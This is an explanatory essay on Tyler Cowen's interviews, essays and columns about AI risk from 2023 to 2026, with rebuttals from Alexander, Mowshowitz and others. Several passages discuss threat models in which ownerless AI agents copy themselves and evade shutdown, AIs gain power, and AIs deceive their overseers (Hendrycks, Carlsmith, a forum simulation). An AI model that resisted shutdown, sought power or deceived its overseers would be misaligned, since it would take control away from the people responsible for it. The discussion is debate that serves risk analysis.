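# Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler and the debate over AI risk, 2023–2025

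## Cowen's podcast, its AI guests and his own use of AI

Tyler Cowen is an American economist at George Mason University and a prominent commentator on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI is a historic change, that nobody can foresee its long-run effects, and that people who predict human extinction have not argued the case properly. He concludes that development should go ahead, and set out that view in a March 2023 essay, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

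Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, though researchers don't agree on a threshold. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. People who think AI poses a serious existential risk, called "worriers" here, include the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. They disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is.

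Cowen writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his George Mason colleague Alex Tabarrok, and he has written columns for Bloomberg and later for The Free Press, an online news and opinion outlet. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason, produces his interview podcast, Conversations with Tyler. Cowen uses the blog to ask readers what he should ask upcoming guests, and some of them complain in the comments when he goes easy on a guest.

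Cowen lets guests off lightly partly by design. In the Conversations with Tyler 2023 Retrospective (2023), he told his producer, Jeff Holmes, that the show had always been about teaching "the art of appreciation." In the Conversations with Tyler 2025 Retrospective (2025), Holmes remarked on how hard Cowen had pressed the psychologist Alison Gopnik about the heritability of IQ, because Cowen usually moves on. The questions he doesn't ask in the AI interviews may therefore reflect the show's format as much as his convictions.

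### A chatbot as guest

Cowen had been asking guests about AI since the start of 2023. He asked the record producer Rick Rubin whether AI would write good songs, and the physicist Jessica Wade how it would affect the gender gap in participation, according to the episode notes in Play Podcasts' *Conversations with Tyler*. On March 23, nine days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, he interviewed the model itself. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan GPT Swift on Jonathan Swift* (2023), released on March 29, GPT-4 plays Swift, who wrote *Gulliver's Travels*, and a Mercatus colleague, Robin Currie, reads its answers aloud.

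Cowen said at the outset that he had cut the phrase "As Jonathan Swift" from the start of many answers, the repeated summaries from the end of some long ones, and a few exchanges where question and answer were both dull. He did not keep prompting until he got a reply he liked, so listeners heard something close to the raw output.

Cowen questioned GPT-4 much as he would a human guest. He asked why Swift, a skeptic of religious doctrine, supported a state church, and the model answered that the Church of Ireland kept social order. Cowen objected that an Anglican establishment in a Catholic country would more likely cause unrest. The model's reply acknowledged the contradiction and cited Swift's loyalty to the established order. Asked for the probability that Swift's companion Stella was really the daughter of his patron, Sir William Temple, it gave about 10%. Cowen also asked about the machine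 in *Gulliver's Travels* that writes books by itself. The model explained it as satire on the belief that technology could produce wisdom automatically, then added that present-day computers do generate text.

GPT-4 was weakest on facts. When Cowen asked for a joke that Swift would have found funny, it offered a couplet about geese and "dull censors" and attributed it to Swift's *On Poetry: A Rhapsody*. GPT-4 almost certainly made the couplet up, since its lines have ten syllables and Swift wrote that poem in lines of eight. Cowen did not challenge it. At the end of the year he joked to Holmes that this guest at least had "a commanding knowledge of history."

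### Agents that nobody owns

Cowen asked his human guests about topics including jobs, media, education and energy, and he kept returning to the legal question of how to treat an AI that nobody owns. In May 2023 he interviewed Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a former member of OpenAI's board, for Conversations with Tyler. The episode, *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI*, came out on June 28 and became the podcast's second most popular of the year.

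Cowen opened by asking whether demand for lawyers would rise or fall over the next five to ten years. Hoffman thought it would rise. Cowen then turned to liability for harm. He said that nobody can sue Google if a man searches for bomb-making instructions and then builds a bomb, and asked how the law should treat a large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Hoffman said the developer should be liable for failures within an extensive set of safety tests, and the user for anything outside it. Cowen asked whether any standard would survive once people learned how to get around the safeguards. Hoffman expected an arms race, as in cybersecurity.

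Cowen pressed Hoffman on agents, AI systems that act on their own, for instance by earning and spending money. Hoffman wanted a rule that every AI must have a person who is responsible for it. "Let's put aside destroying the world and killing people," Cowen said, and he raised cases where the rule might fail. The owner might die without a will, the company that owned the bot might go bankrupt, or the bot might come from Estonia behind encryption that nobody could trace. He thought many such bots would reproduce "for Darwinian reasons" whether or not governments banned them. He therefore preferred to legalize and tax them, since an untaxed bot would undercut workers who might be paying 40 percent in tax. Hoffman agreed that bots should be taxed but not that they should be allowed to run free. He said that if someone released a self-evolving bot today, people should capture it or kill it.

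Nearly two years later Cowen put the problem to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). He imagined someone sending an ownerless agent to Africa, where 98 percent of what it does helps people and the rest goes wrong, and asked whether anyone could sue it. Clark admitted that he had no answer. Cowen guessed that there would be a separate body of law for agents, which the AIs might write themselves. He did not want a court to trace harm back to Anthropic thirty years later because a distant descendant of one of its systems had caused it. An independent agent would either hold some capital or get "hunted down and shut off." Clark said that shutting agents off raises serious ethical problems if they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally.

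Cowen returned to the subject in October 2025 with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said that oversight should begin at some threshold of capability, such as a serious probability that an agent could copy itself across the internet and drain bank accounts. Cowen then raised a harder case, in which the agent rents its computing from a "semi-rogue nation" and nobody can simply turn it off. Altman thought governments should urgently solve that problem for human criminals first, since AI would be a worse version of it. Cowen added that AI would also improve the defense.

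Over three interviews, Cowen moved from liability and taxes to an agent that copies itself, belongs to no one and has no off switch, which is close to what people worried about AI risk fear. His remedies were capital requirements, sanctions and defensive AI, all of which assume that the people enforcing the rules remain a match for the agent. He asked Altman whether governments would be able to do anything, and he conceded that America can do little about North Korean cyberattacks. But he never extended the question to an agent more capable than its pursuers, which is the starting point for those who worry about AI risk.

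### Competition, sovereignty and persuasion

Cowen came closest to asking about safety when he asked Clark about market structure. Cowen's former colleague Vernon Smith had argued that a sector with six or more competitors behaves much like perfect competition, and at least six firms were already building language models. Cowen asked what room any of them had to behave better than staying in business required.

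Clark compared the AI companies to carmakers whose customers are mostly teenagers, who want to know how fast the car goes and whether it comes in red. Businesses that run fleets ask about seat belts and accident rates, he said, and AI companies were beginning to see customers like that. Cowen took this to mean that insurance prices would have to provide the incentive for safety, but said the law on AI liability was too unclear for that. Clark preferred common disclosure standards. Cowen doubted those as well, because information mostly moves people to protect themselves. People know a great deal about global warming, he said, and for the most part still eat meat. He was "more inclined to be an accelerationist" and definitely expected the benefits to outpace the downsides. This is an odd conclusion, because he had just argued that competition drives out voluntary caution and that neither disclosure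 nor liability law, as it stood, would make up for it, and he proposed no alternative.

Cowen also told Clark that countries would reach no meaningful agreement on the hard parts of AI. Clark said he agreed 90 percent, but held out some hope for a kind of nonproliferation deal between the United States and China. Cowen replied that even NAFTA, one of the easiest agreements, had not stuck. With Altman, he worried about the state doing too much. The federal government insures nuclear plants, and Cowen did not want it to become AI's insurer "of first resort." Altman did not want that either, but he thought AI would grow so large that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort, even without a formal commitment.

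Cowen revealed his own preferences more clearly on national sovereignty than on any other topic. In 2023 he had asked Hoffman whether Israel should keep a strategic reserve of AI chips in case the US government used access to models as a foreign-policy tool. With Clark he went further, asking what would be left of the Peruvian government if Peru handed its schools, social security and defense to AIs, most of them American. Clark described an Anthropic experiment that gathered principles from the American public to guide its model, Claude, and suggested that governments would still represent their people's values. Cowen suspected that much of this would be "fig leaves," such as AIs with Peruvian accents and flags on the phones. He added that such a world seemed better to him, though he was not sure people wanted it.

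Cowen applied the same idea to China. If Chinese models partly build on American ones, he suggested, the Communist Party might absorb the American models' cosmopolitan good humor and slowly lose control, no longer "the smartest entity in China." Clark expected the party to anticipate this and build systems with radically different values. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's one form of safety training concerned loyalty to parts of party doctrine. People worried about AI risk want to prevent, among other outcomes, a permanent handover of decisions to machines, but Cowen can picture a gradual handover that leaves people better off. He therefore disagrees with them about what would count as a catastrophe as well as how likely one is.

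Cowen discussed AI consciousness only briefly with Clark before asking when he expected to talk to a dolphin. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, believes that today's systems are conscious, as Cowen understood him, and Cowen called that view crazy. Clark said that he agonized over the question. Current systems seemed to him conscious only as "a tongue without a brain" might be, responding to stimuli in very complicated ways but with no lasting memory or sense of self. He thought they were heading toward something more, and feared that people would one day see the treatment of AI systems as a great crime.

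Something similar happened with Altman, near the end of the hour. Altman said most thinking about AI safety falls into two camps, one worried that bad people will use AI to do harm and the other that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over the world. He found a third possibility scarier. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something without any person or AI intending it. Cowen replied in two sentences that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and that he worried about this less than many of his friends in AI did, then moved to his last question.

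Cowen's reply does not quite answer Altman's point. A lecturer's difficulty in changing minds is evidence about open argument with one class at a time, whereas Altman was describing small shifts across a vast audience. By Altman's figure, 10 percent of the world was using ChatGPT that week. Earlier in the conversation, Cowen had mentioned using GPT-5 to find almost every hotel and meal on a summer trip through France and Spain. Taking restaurant tips is very different from changing one's beliefs, but it shows how readily even a man who is hard to persuade will rely on a source he trusts.

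Altman's third scenario got more attention than extinction did in any of these interviews. Cowen did not ask Hoffman, Clark or Altman about extinction, and mentioned the end of the world only to set it aside. His guests on AI were also people who build or finance it. Podbean lists another episode with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on "AI and Dynamism." The Play Podcasts list has no episode with Yudkowsky, Alexander or Mowshowitz between November 2022 and early May 2023, as argument over ChatGPT took off. But Clark and Altman both volunteered fears that Cowen did not share.

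### Books for readers and for machines

Cowen's working habits changed faster than his interviewing. He wrote most of *GOAT: Who Is the Greatest Economist of All Time and Why Does It Matter?* in the worst months of the Covid pandemic, using classic texts he owned or could find online, then left it unpublished. When GPT-4 came out, he decided to make *GOAT* the first book published inside the model. Mercatus released the text, about 100,000 words, for free in 2023, with a GPT-4 app that Holmes helped build. Readers can read the book straight through or ask the app to summarize a chapter, fill in background, or point out possible mistakes by Cowen.

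Cowen's favorite example was a reader who wants three anecdotes about Keynes for a cocktail party but doesn't want to read the chapter. He admitted to Holmes that there was some "Straussian mocking of the reader" in this, after the philosopher Leo Strauss, who looked for hidden messages in old books, but he also meant it seriously. He said that most people who buy books do not read them, and that authors should welcome competition from summaries and podcasts because it shows them what they can do that a summary cannot. He planned to use the book and its app in his graduate course on the history of economic thought.

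Cowen has since said that he now writes partly for AI readers, and his reasons were already forming in 2023. In the Hoffman episode of Conversations with Tyler, he asked whether he should spend a year talking to an AI and grading its answers until it became an excellent Tyler Cowen bot. Hoffman told him to start experimenting but not to spend much time on it yet, because the technology would improve. Cowen concluded that investing in such bots would soon be "the new way to have influence." In December he told Holmes that many people would play with language models instead of reading books, and that he was giving more talks because writing alone no longer seemed enough. Because he expected people to meet his ideas through models, he had good reason to care what text went into them. The interviewer Dan Shipper soon compared a Cowen bot's answers with Cowen's own, and Cowen (2024), in *My podcast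 on how to use GPT-4*, invited his blog's readers to judge how well the bot did.

Language models also changed how Cowen prepares for the podcast. The ultramarathon organizer Lazarus Lake had written little, so Cowen prepared mostly by asking GPT a series of background questions. For the Buddhism scholar Donald Lopez, he read perhaps 30 books and filled the gaps by querying models. He credits the models with letting the show release more episodes, though the count rose only from 33 in 2023 to 36 in 2025, both records at the time. The models mostly saved Cowen reading time, and Holmes thought their effect on the rest of the production was marginal.

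Cowen and Tabarrok drew on this kind of practice for a 2023 paper on learning and teaching economics with language models. Its main advice is to ask detailed, specific questions and keep following up. Cowen had given Hoffman similar advice when Hoffman complained that GPT-4 suggested bland interview questions. Cowen said that asking it what to ask a guest gets a dull answer, and that a better prompt would be "What's the weirdest question you can imagine concerning both science fiction novels and LLMs?"

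The obvious hazard of this method is that it can attribute plausible errors to real authors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, has recounted how Cowen posted, and later deleted, a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had invented. The geese in the Swift episode are the same sort of error. Cowen tolerates a good deal of error in his tools. He guessed that a future program for stripping a book of everything he already knew would be 87 percent accurate, and said that would be fine, since he could not be certain of doing better himself. That standard is sensible for deciding which pages to skip, but quotations need greater accuracy.

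In March 2026 Cowen published a monograph on the decline of marginalist economics, the tradition that explains prices and choices by the value of one more unit of a good. He released an AI version alongside the text, as he had with *GOAT*.

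## The March 2023 argument for going ahead despite uncertainty

At the start of 2023 Cowen still dismissed, on technical grounds, the idea of AI destroying the world. In *Progress Studies*, an interview with Jon Baskin published that January in the magazine The Point, he said he had never found the scenario convincing. He said that a language model did not think and did not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it destroy the world, in a passage excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. Those reasons depended on what models could do at the time, and within months he was asking Reid Hoffman about bots that earn money and reproduce. In March he gave a different argument, meant to hold however capable AI becomes.

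He published it as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution. It has seven steps:

1. For as long as most Americans have been alive, their country has dominated much of the world and kept them physically safe, and they have seen no truly radical technological change. They have lived in a bubble "outside of history."
2. AI is ending the technological calm, and events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the American dominance. Hardly anyone is ready for this. Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, though there will be plenty of bad.
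3. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels. The printing press made the scientific revolution possible and also gave the world the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, yet anyone replaying history would choose to have it. People can forecast the short-run effects of a new technology, imperfectly, but not what follows.
4. The right attitude to AI's long-run effects is therefore "radical agnosticism," on which every specific scenario is unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility like all the others, and debating the worriers on their own terms is a mistake.
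5. Destruction is easier to describe than survival, because a story of survival has to show how a whole changed society hangs together. The longer people argue about AI from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they get.
6. The old stability will end whatever anyone does about AI, so standing still is not an option. People can only choose whether to get something in return for the upheaval.
7. AI offers a lot in return, including cheap intelligence, help with other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American leadership. Waiting might bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and countries that can't make the UN work will not agree to stop together.

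Cowen concluded that "we should take the plunge." He also said that he favored constructive work on alignment, as he would favor improving any technology, and had funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. The Free Press reprinted the essay in May, the week Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned against scaling AI up further before people knew whether they could control it. The outlet's founder, Bari Weiss, called Cowen's essay the best she had read on the subject.

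Although Cowen denies that anyone can predict AI's long-run effects, he expects the good to outweigh the bad and AI to help with other existential risks. The history of printing and fire supports these forecasts only a little, since people can look back only on technologies that humanity survived.

### Alexander's three readings

Scott Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, so he tried three different versions.

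Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely wipe out humanity, and that we are too uncertain about AI to move far from that low base rate. Alexander asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting an alien starship, 100 miles long, approaching Earth. There is no base rate for starships, and few people would conclude from their ignorance that they were safe. The base rate also depends on the comparison chosen. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one, and each time the older one disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second comparison is loose, since *Homo habilis* did not design or test *Homo erectus*, but Cowen also gives no reason to group AI with inventions like the printing press.

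Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is one of, say, a hundred possibilities, and so has about a 1% chance. Alexander objects that this treats every possibility as equally specific and equally likely. In the alien ship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium, or the ship might be empty, but thinking up more such stories doesn't make the ship any safer.

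The method fails even if the stories are equally likely. Suppose AI has 100 mutually exclusive futures with a 1% chance each, and 20 of them end in extinction. Each future is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the risk of extinction is 20%. If only one of the hundred ends in extinction, the risk is 1%. Cowen's premise is true in both cases. To call extinction a distant possibility, he needs a rough estimate of the total probability of the futures that end in it, and that is a judgment about the long run.

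On Alexander's last reading of Cowen's argument, anything unproven has zero chance of being true. He compares this to the doctors who, early in the Covid pandemic, found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did. Cowen did not go that far, since he called human extinction from AI a "distant possibility", but he gave no number. Alexander put the chance at 33% and asked whether Cowen meant that, 1%, or the 5–10% that Alexander took to be the median AI researcher's estimate.

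Alexander then went too far by saying that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific case. This rule would give 50% each to the statements that the starship's crew has come only to trade, only to preach, and only to kill. That adds up to 150%, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements can't exceed 100% in total. The rule gives a usable answer to a single yes-or-no question but fails when someone divides the possibilities differently, which is the fault Alexander had just found in counting scenarios. Still, total ignorance supports 1% no better than 50%, and neither Alexander's 33% nor his demand that Cowen name a figure depends on the rule.

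### Mowshowitz's reply, step by step

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage and agreed with more of it than Alexander did. He thought nearly every technology of the past 10,000 years had been good, including many that governments had suppressed. He accepted the risks of GPT-4 and saw no way to prevent GPT-5. On a minor point, he doubted that Americans had lived outside history, since he had lived through the shift from rotary phones to the internet and through March 2020.

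Mowshowitz objected mainly to the comparison with past inventions. Printing presses and steam engines extended what people could do, he argued, whereas advanced AI would be a new source of intelligence, faster than people and easy to copy. Someone would give it goals, and taking control of the future would help it achieve almost any ambitious goal. He thought people could make broad forecasts like this one without a detailed scenario. An observer at the discovery of fire could not have foreseen the steam engine but might well have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

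Cowen's agnosticism is an objection to a detailed story of doom, but not to this argument, because "something smarter than us ends up in charge" covers many scenarios and can be likely even when each of them is improbable. Mowshowitz went further and argued that true agnosticism ought to make people pessimistic, because most possible arrangements of the world contain little that humans value. That is much less convincing, because companies train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones that customers find useful, rather than drawing them at random from all possible minds. Counting possible minds, like counting possible futures, doesn't give a probability.

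Mowshowitz said Cowen's account of how worriers become pessimistic did not describe him. He said Earth suits people because human intelligence has shaped it without a rival, and worriers like him expected that to change. They were not giving up on a complicated future and settling for "boom." Cowen may be right about the psychology of some worriers, but that doesn't settle whether their argument is sound.

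Cowen also anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answered that the flight was leaving anyway. Mowshowitz replied that if everyone must eventually fly, people should work on airplane safety first. Cowen had also asked what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence, and Mowshowitz answered that one that wants to survive would do so. On China, Mowshowitz supposed for the sake of argument that AGI built quickly in America had a 50% chance of killing everyone and AGI built in China a 75% chance. Racing might then be the better choice, he argued, but people should make it knowing that the risk was 50%, and not treat an undefined risk as almost zero.

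### A defense from Hume

Cowen's best defense on prediction comes from the empiricism of David Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that people learn about cause and effect from experience, not by deduction from ideas alone. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, so chains of reasoning about what one would do deserve little confidence, however tidy. In Hume's *History of England*, too, events that look like the work of farsighted individuals turn out to depend on many circumstances that nobody at the time could grasp. On this view, Cowen is right to bring up China, because context may matter more than the technology's internal logic.

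Cowen mocked the "nine-part argument" built on concepts from LessWrong, the online forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Arithmetic partly supports his criticism. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all nine are true is 39%. At 70% a step, it is 4%. People who are nearly certain of doom should take that seriously. But if a step is false, that removes only one reason for expecting disaster, and there may be others.

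Humean caution also applies to optimists. People who follow it widen their range of estimates, which brings someone at 95% down and may well push someone at 0.1% up. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that future evidence will justify a 5% risk of catastrophe must put the risk today at a tenth of 5%, or 0.5%, at least. Defenders of the Humean view mostly accept this and recommend experiments on real systems and research funding spread across several possibilities. Cowen's funding of alignment work fits that advice better than his phrase "distant possibility" does.

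### Whether anyone could pause

Cowen claimed that nobody can predict what AI will do in the long run, and that no workable pause exists. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, though people often conflate them. It rests on short-run political judgments that China would carry on, that governments would not reach an agreement, and that Washington would run a pause badly. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 33% could accept all three.

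Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher who debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference, came close to that position in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He agreed that America had to stay ahead of China and that a six-month pause would accomplish little at that point, but he rejected the agnosticism. He recalled that about a year earlier Cowen had said forecasts of AGI arriving soon made his head hurt, and he said the people who had forecast AI's progress correctly were now the ones worried about controlling it. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years.

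Cowen had complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz neither reasoned historically nor addressed China. This was fair to Alexander but not to Mowshowitz, who had done some of both. Aschenbrenner's reply was largely about those two subjects, and it used the Cold War to provide the historical reasoning Cowen wanted. He argued that if AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, its owners would need reliable command over it, as they do over nuclear weapons, and researchers did not yet know how to provide that. He proposed a crash program of alignment research and independent audits. Labs could proceed unless an audit found that a model could do catastrophic damage and lacked adequate safeguards.

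His proposals also show the limits of the case against a pause. Even if a pause would fail, the risk might not be small, and audits and safety research might still work.

### Bloomberg columns and a changing view of China

In an open letter days after the essay, Elon Musk and many AI researchers asked for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. In *The permanent pause?* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, Cowen conceded that few people opposed most of the safeguards the signers listed, such as audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. But he complained that the signers showed no awareness of public choice, the branch of economics that studies politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. He asked how well they expected Congress to handle the next debt-ceiling crisis, and how labs would stop making progress while still improving their safety tests.

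In his April 3 Bloomberg column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), Cowen added that a slowdown would politicize AI and harm national security, and could drain talent from some of America's most innovative companies. He argued that even a voluntary pause would attract regulators, and that it was unclear what proof would allow work to resume. He also promoted other people's objections so thoroughly that Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, in effect thanked him for making sure Mowshowitz didn't miss any.

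Libertarians made similar points. Ronald Bailey of Reason magazine argued in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* (2023) that people advance by trial and error and that a pause wouldn't work. Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) recommended relying on civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts, and making new rules as actual problems arose. On EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, Cowen found people worried about AI too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state" over a risk that was far from certain, according to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*.

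By May 2024 Cowen thought the argument was over. In his Bloomberg column that month, which appeared in Financial Advisor as *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead*, he wrote that the movement had peaked with the pause letter. His Marginal Revolution post on the topic had a question as its title, *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). He now saw the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures as the biggest obstacle to development, and he singled out a California bill that, by his account, would require advance approval for advanced systems. He argued that nobody had made the printing press or the computer safe beforehand, and that the way to make AI safe was to build it, offer it to users and keep improving it.

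This is sound advice for most software problems, because somebody is still around to fix them. But people worried about AI risk fear a mistake that leaves nobody able to fix it. Cowen's appeal to the printing press depends on the assumption that AI errors can be corrected.

Cowen's view of China changed more than his view of regulation. In February 2026 he appeared in *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), an episode of The Long Game, a podcast hosted by former national security officials Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer. He said that America would not beat China and that China probably would not beat America. He expected Chinese models to be about a year behind and gave a 10% chance that the Communist Party would reject AI as too subversive. He also expected two big AI networks, one American and one Chinese, and some wary cooperation between the two countries against smaller troublemakers.

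Two things he said there weaken his 2023 argument. He thought the smartest AIs were Western in outlook because the best writing on the internet and in books is mostly Western, and he called this arguably the greatest soft-power victory in history. If Chinese models share that outlook, as he had suggested to Clark, a "more Chinese" alignment problem looks less alarming. He also said that Chinese companies distill American models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' outputs. If so, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat. The military rivalry still remains, and Cowen feared China might push the United States out of much of Asia.

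### The economists' statement

On July 13, 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement with more than 200 signatures, including 16 from Nobel laureates. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it as a call to prepare. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the full text and named Cowen among the signatories, along with Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson. The signatories agreed that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mentioned large-scale job losses and large gains in living standards. They said that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand this and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would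 steer AI toward complementing people.

The text contains nothing about extinction, a pause or licensing. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, declined to sign it because he could find no policy in it and did not want people to associate him with whatever the organizers proposed next, as he wrote in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* on Noahpinion.

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, attacked the statement on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He said that economists justify regulation by identifying a market failure, showing how a rule would correct it, and considering how the rule itself might go wrong. "But where's the market failure?" he asked. He predicted that regulators with power over new models would use it to censor them, and that established companies would welcome rules that kept out competitors. He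 found it absurd to steer a technology while admitting that nobody knows what it will do.

Cowen could have written much of this in 2023. Cochrane even argued that America could slow AI at home but not in China. Cochrane's complaint is fair to the statement as worded, because job losses from a new technology are not in themselves a market failure. It is weaker against people worried about AI catastrophe, because a company that would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. That is a standard market failure, and Cowen had raised a similar problem in conversation with Jack Clark.

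The podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, said that at least two signatories wanted regulators to approve frontier models before release, but did not name them. Cowen's signature is not evidence that he agrees with them, and in 2024 he had counted a bill of that kind as an obstacle to progress. Two days after the statement came out, he recorded *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) for Conversations with Tyler with a fellow signatory who had helped revise the text. Both men had signed the same sentence about complementing humans but evidently expected different things from it. Acemoglu worried that companies would automate existing work without creating enough new tasks for people. Cowen said of automation, "I just think it's great," and pointed out that labor's share of American income, adjusted for pay in company stock, had fallen only from 62 to 60 percent.

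Cowen also told Acemoglu that he was close to believing that an educated elite mostly knows best and should decide policy as far as possible. Cochrane would be very unlikely to say that, because he expects political movements to capture the regulators. Cowen shares the libertarians' dislike of advance approval, but he has more faith in experts than they do, and since 2023 he has cared a great deal about American power.

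In August 2026 a friend asked Cowen what could stop AI or slow it significantly. "Not much," he answered in a column for The Free Press. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks, and Cowen thought some big AI companies might go bankrupt. He did not expect bankruptcies to affect the technology much, since Amazon and Google had kept growing after the dot-com crash. He wrote that politics and the economy would affect the exact speed of AI's progress, but less than the logic of AI itself.

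## His demand for formal models, journal articles and market bets

Cowen thinks people worried about AI risk bear the burden of proof. Since 2023 he has asked them for a formal model, papers in peer-reviewed journals and bets in financial markets. A model would show whether their conclusion follows from assumptions that other people can inspect, and referees might catch mistakes that friends overlook. A bet is evidence of how strongly the bettor believes what he says.

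### The post on Hendrycks

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection would favor AIs over humans. He reasoned that competing companies and armies would keep copying whichever AIs win, and that the winners may be selfish and deceptive. He put the chance of doom above 80%. In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that he did not understand why Hendrycks saw so much force in his own paper, given that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and Hendrycks had not built one.

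One of the two ingredients Cowen wanted in a formal model was consumer choice. He argued that AIs will evolve to please people, at least in the early days, because people keep and recommend the ones that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that many customers would choose ruthless AIs, since he didn't look for ruthlessness in his own research assistants.

The other was the principal-agent contract, the economist's standard tool for getting someone to work in your interest when you can't watch everything they do. If the agent doesn't mind risk, you can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever the work earns, so it has every reason to do the job well. An agent that dislikes risk needs a safer deal and will slack off somewhat under it. Cowen still expected it to do a fair amount of work, since people would stop investing in AIs that did none.

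These are good questions, and by Cowen's account Hendrycks barely touched them. But Cowen attached "at least for a while" to both ingredients, and people worried about AI risk fear what comes afterward. Customers choose AIs that seem helpful, but this is a less reliable way to select helpful AIs once an AI can tell what customers are checking. A contract works only as long as the agent can't take the money and ignore the court. A useful model would have to show how long those conditions last. Cowen didn't offer one either, though he asked his readers for references.

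Cowen also asked what standard of risk communication entitled Hendrycks to announce a figure above 80%, and whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

### The EconTalk challenge

Cowen extended the complaint to the whole field a month later on EconTalk. He said that anyone can look at the models of Covid or climate change, judge them and check them against data. He had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and said that in about 20 years of discussion "there isn't a single model done."

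*Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), linked to a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge such a model by October 15, 2023. The market was a bet on Cowen's opinion more than on the state of research. One commenter had already built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The commenter sent it to Cowen, who agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

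Another commenter suggested a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
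| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

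The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. He told readers to hold the numbers very lightly. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warned that adding premises tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to put any step near 100%. But a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product is a lower bound.

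Carlsmith's chain is mathematical, but an economist might well not call it a model. A simple epidemic model generates the whole course of an outbreak from a few rates, such as how many people each patient infects and how fast patients recover. Researchers can measure those rates and check the forecast. Carlsmith's arithmetic only combines judgments he made beforehand. It leaves out the interactions among companies, customers, regulators and AIs that Cowen had wanted Hendrycks to model. Modeling Transformative AI Risks, a more elaborate project discussed on LessWrong, arranges similar steps in a causal diagram and can use separate forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but its later steps still depend on expert opinion.

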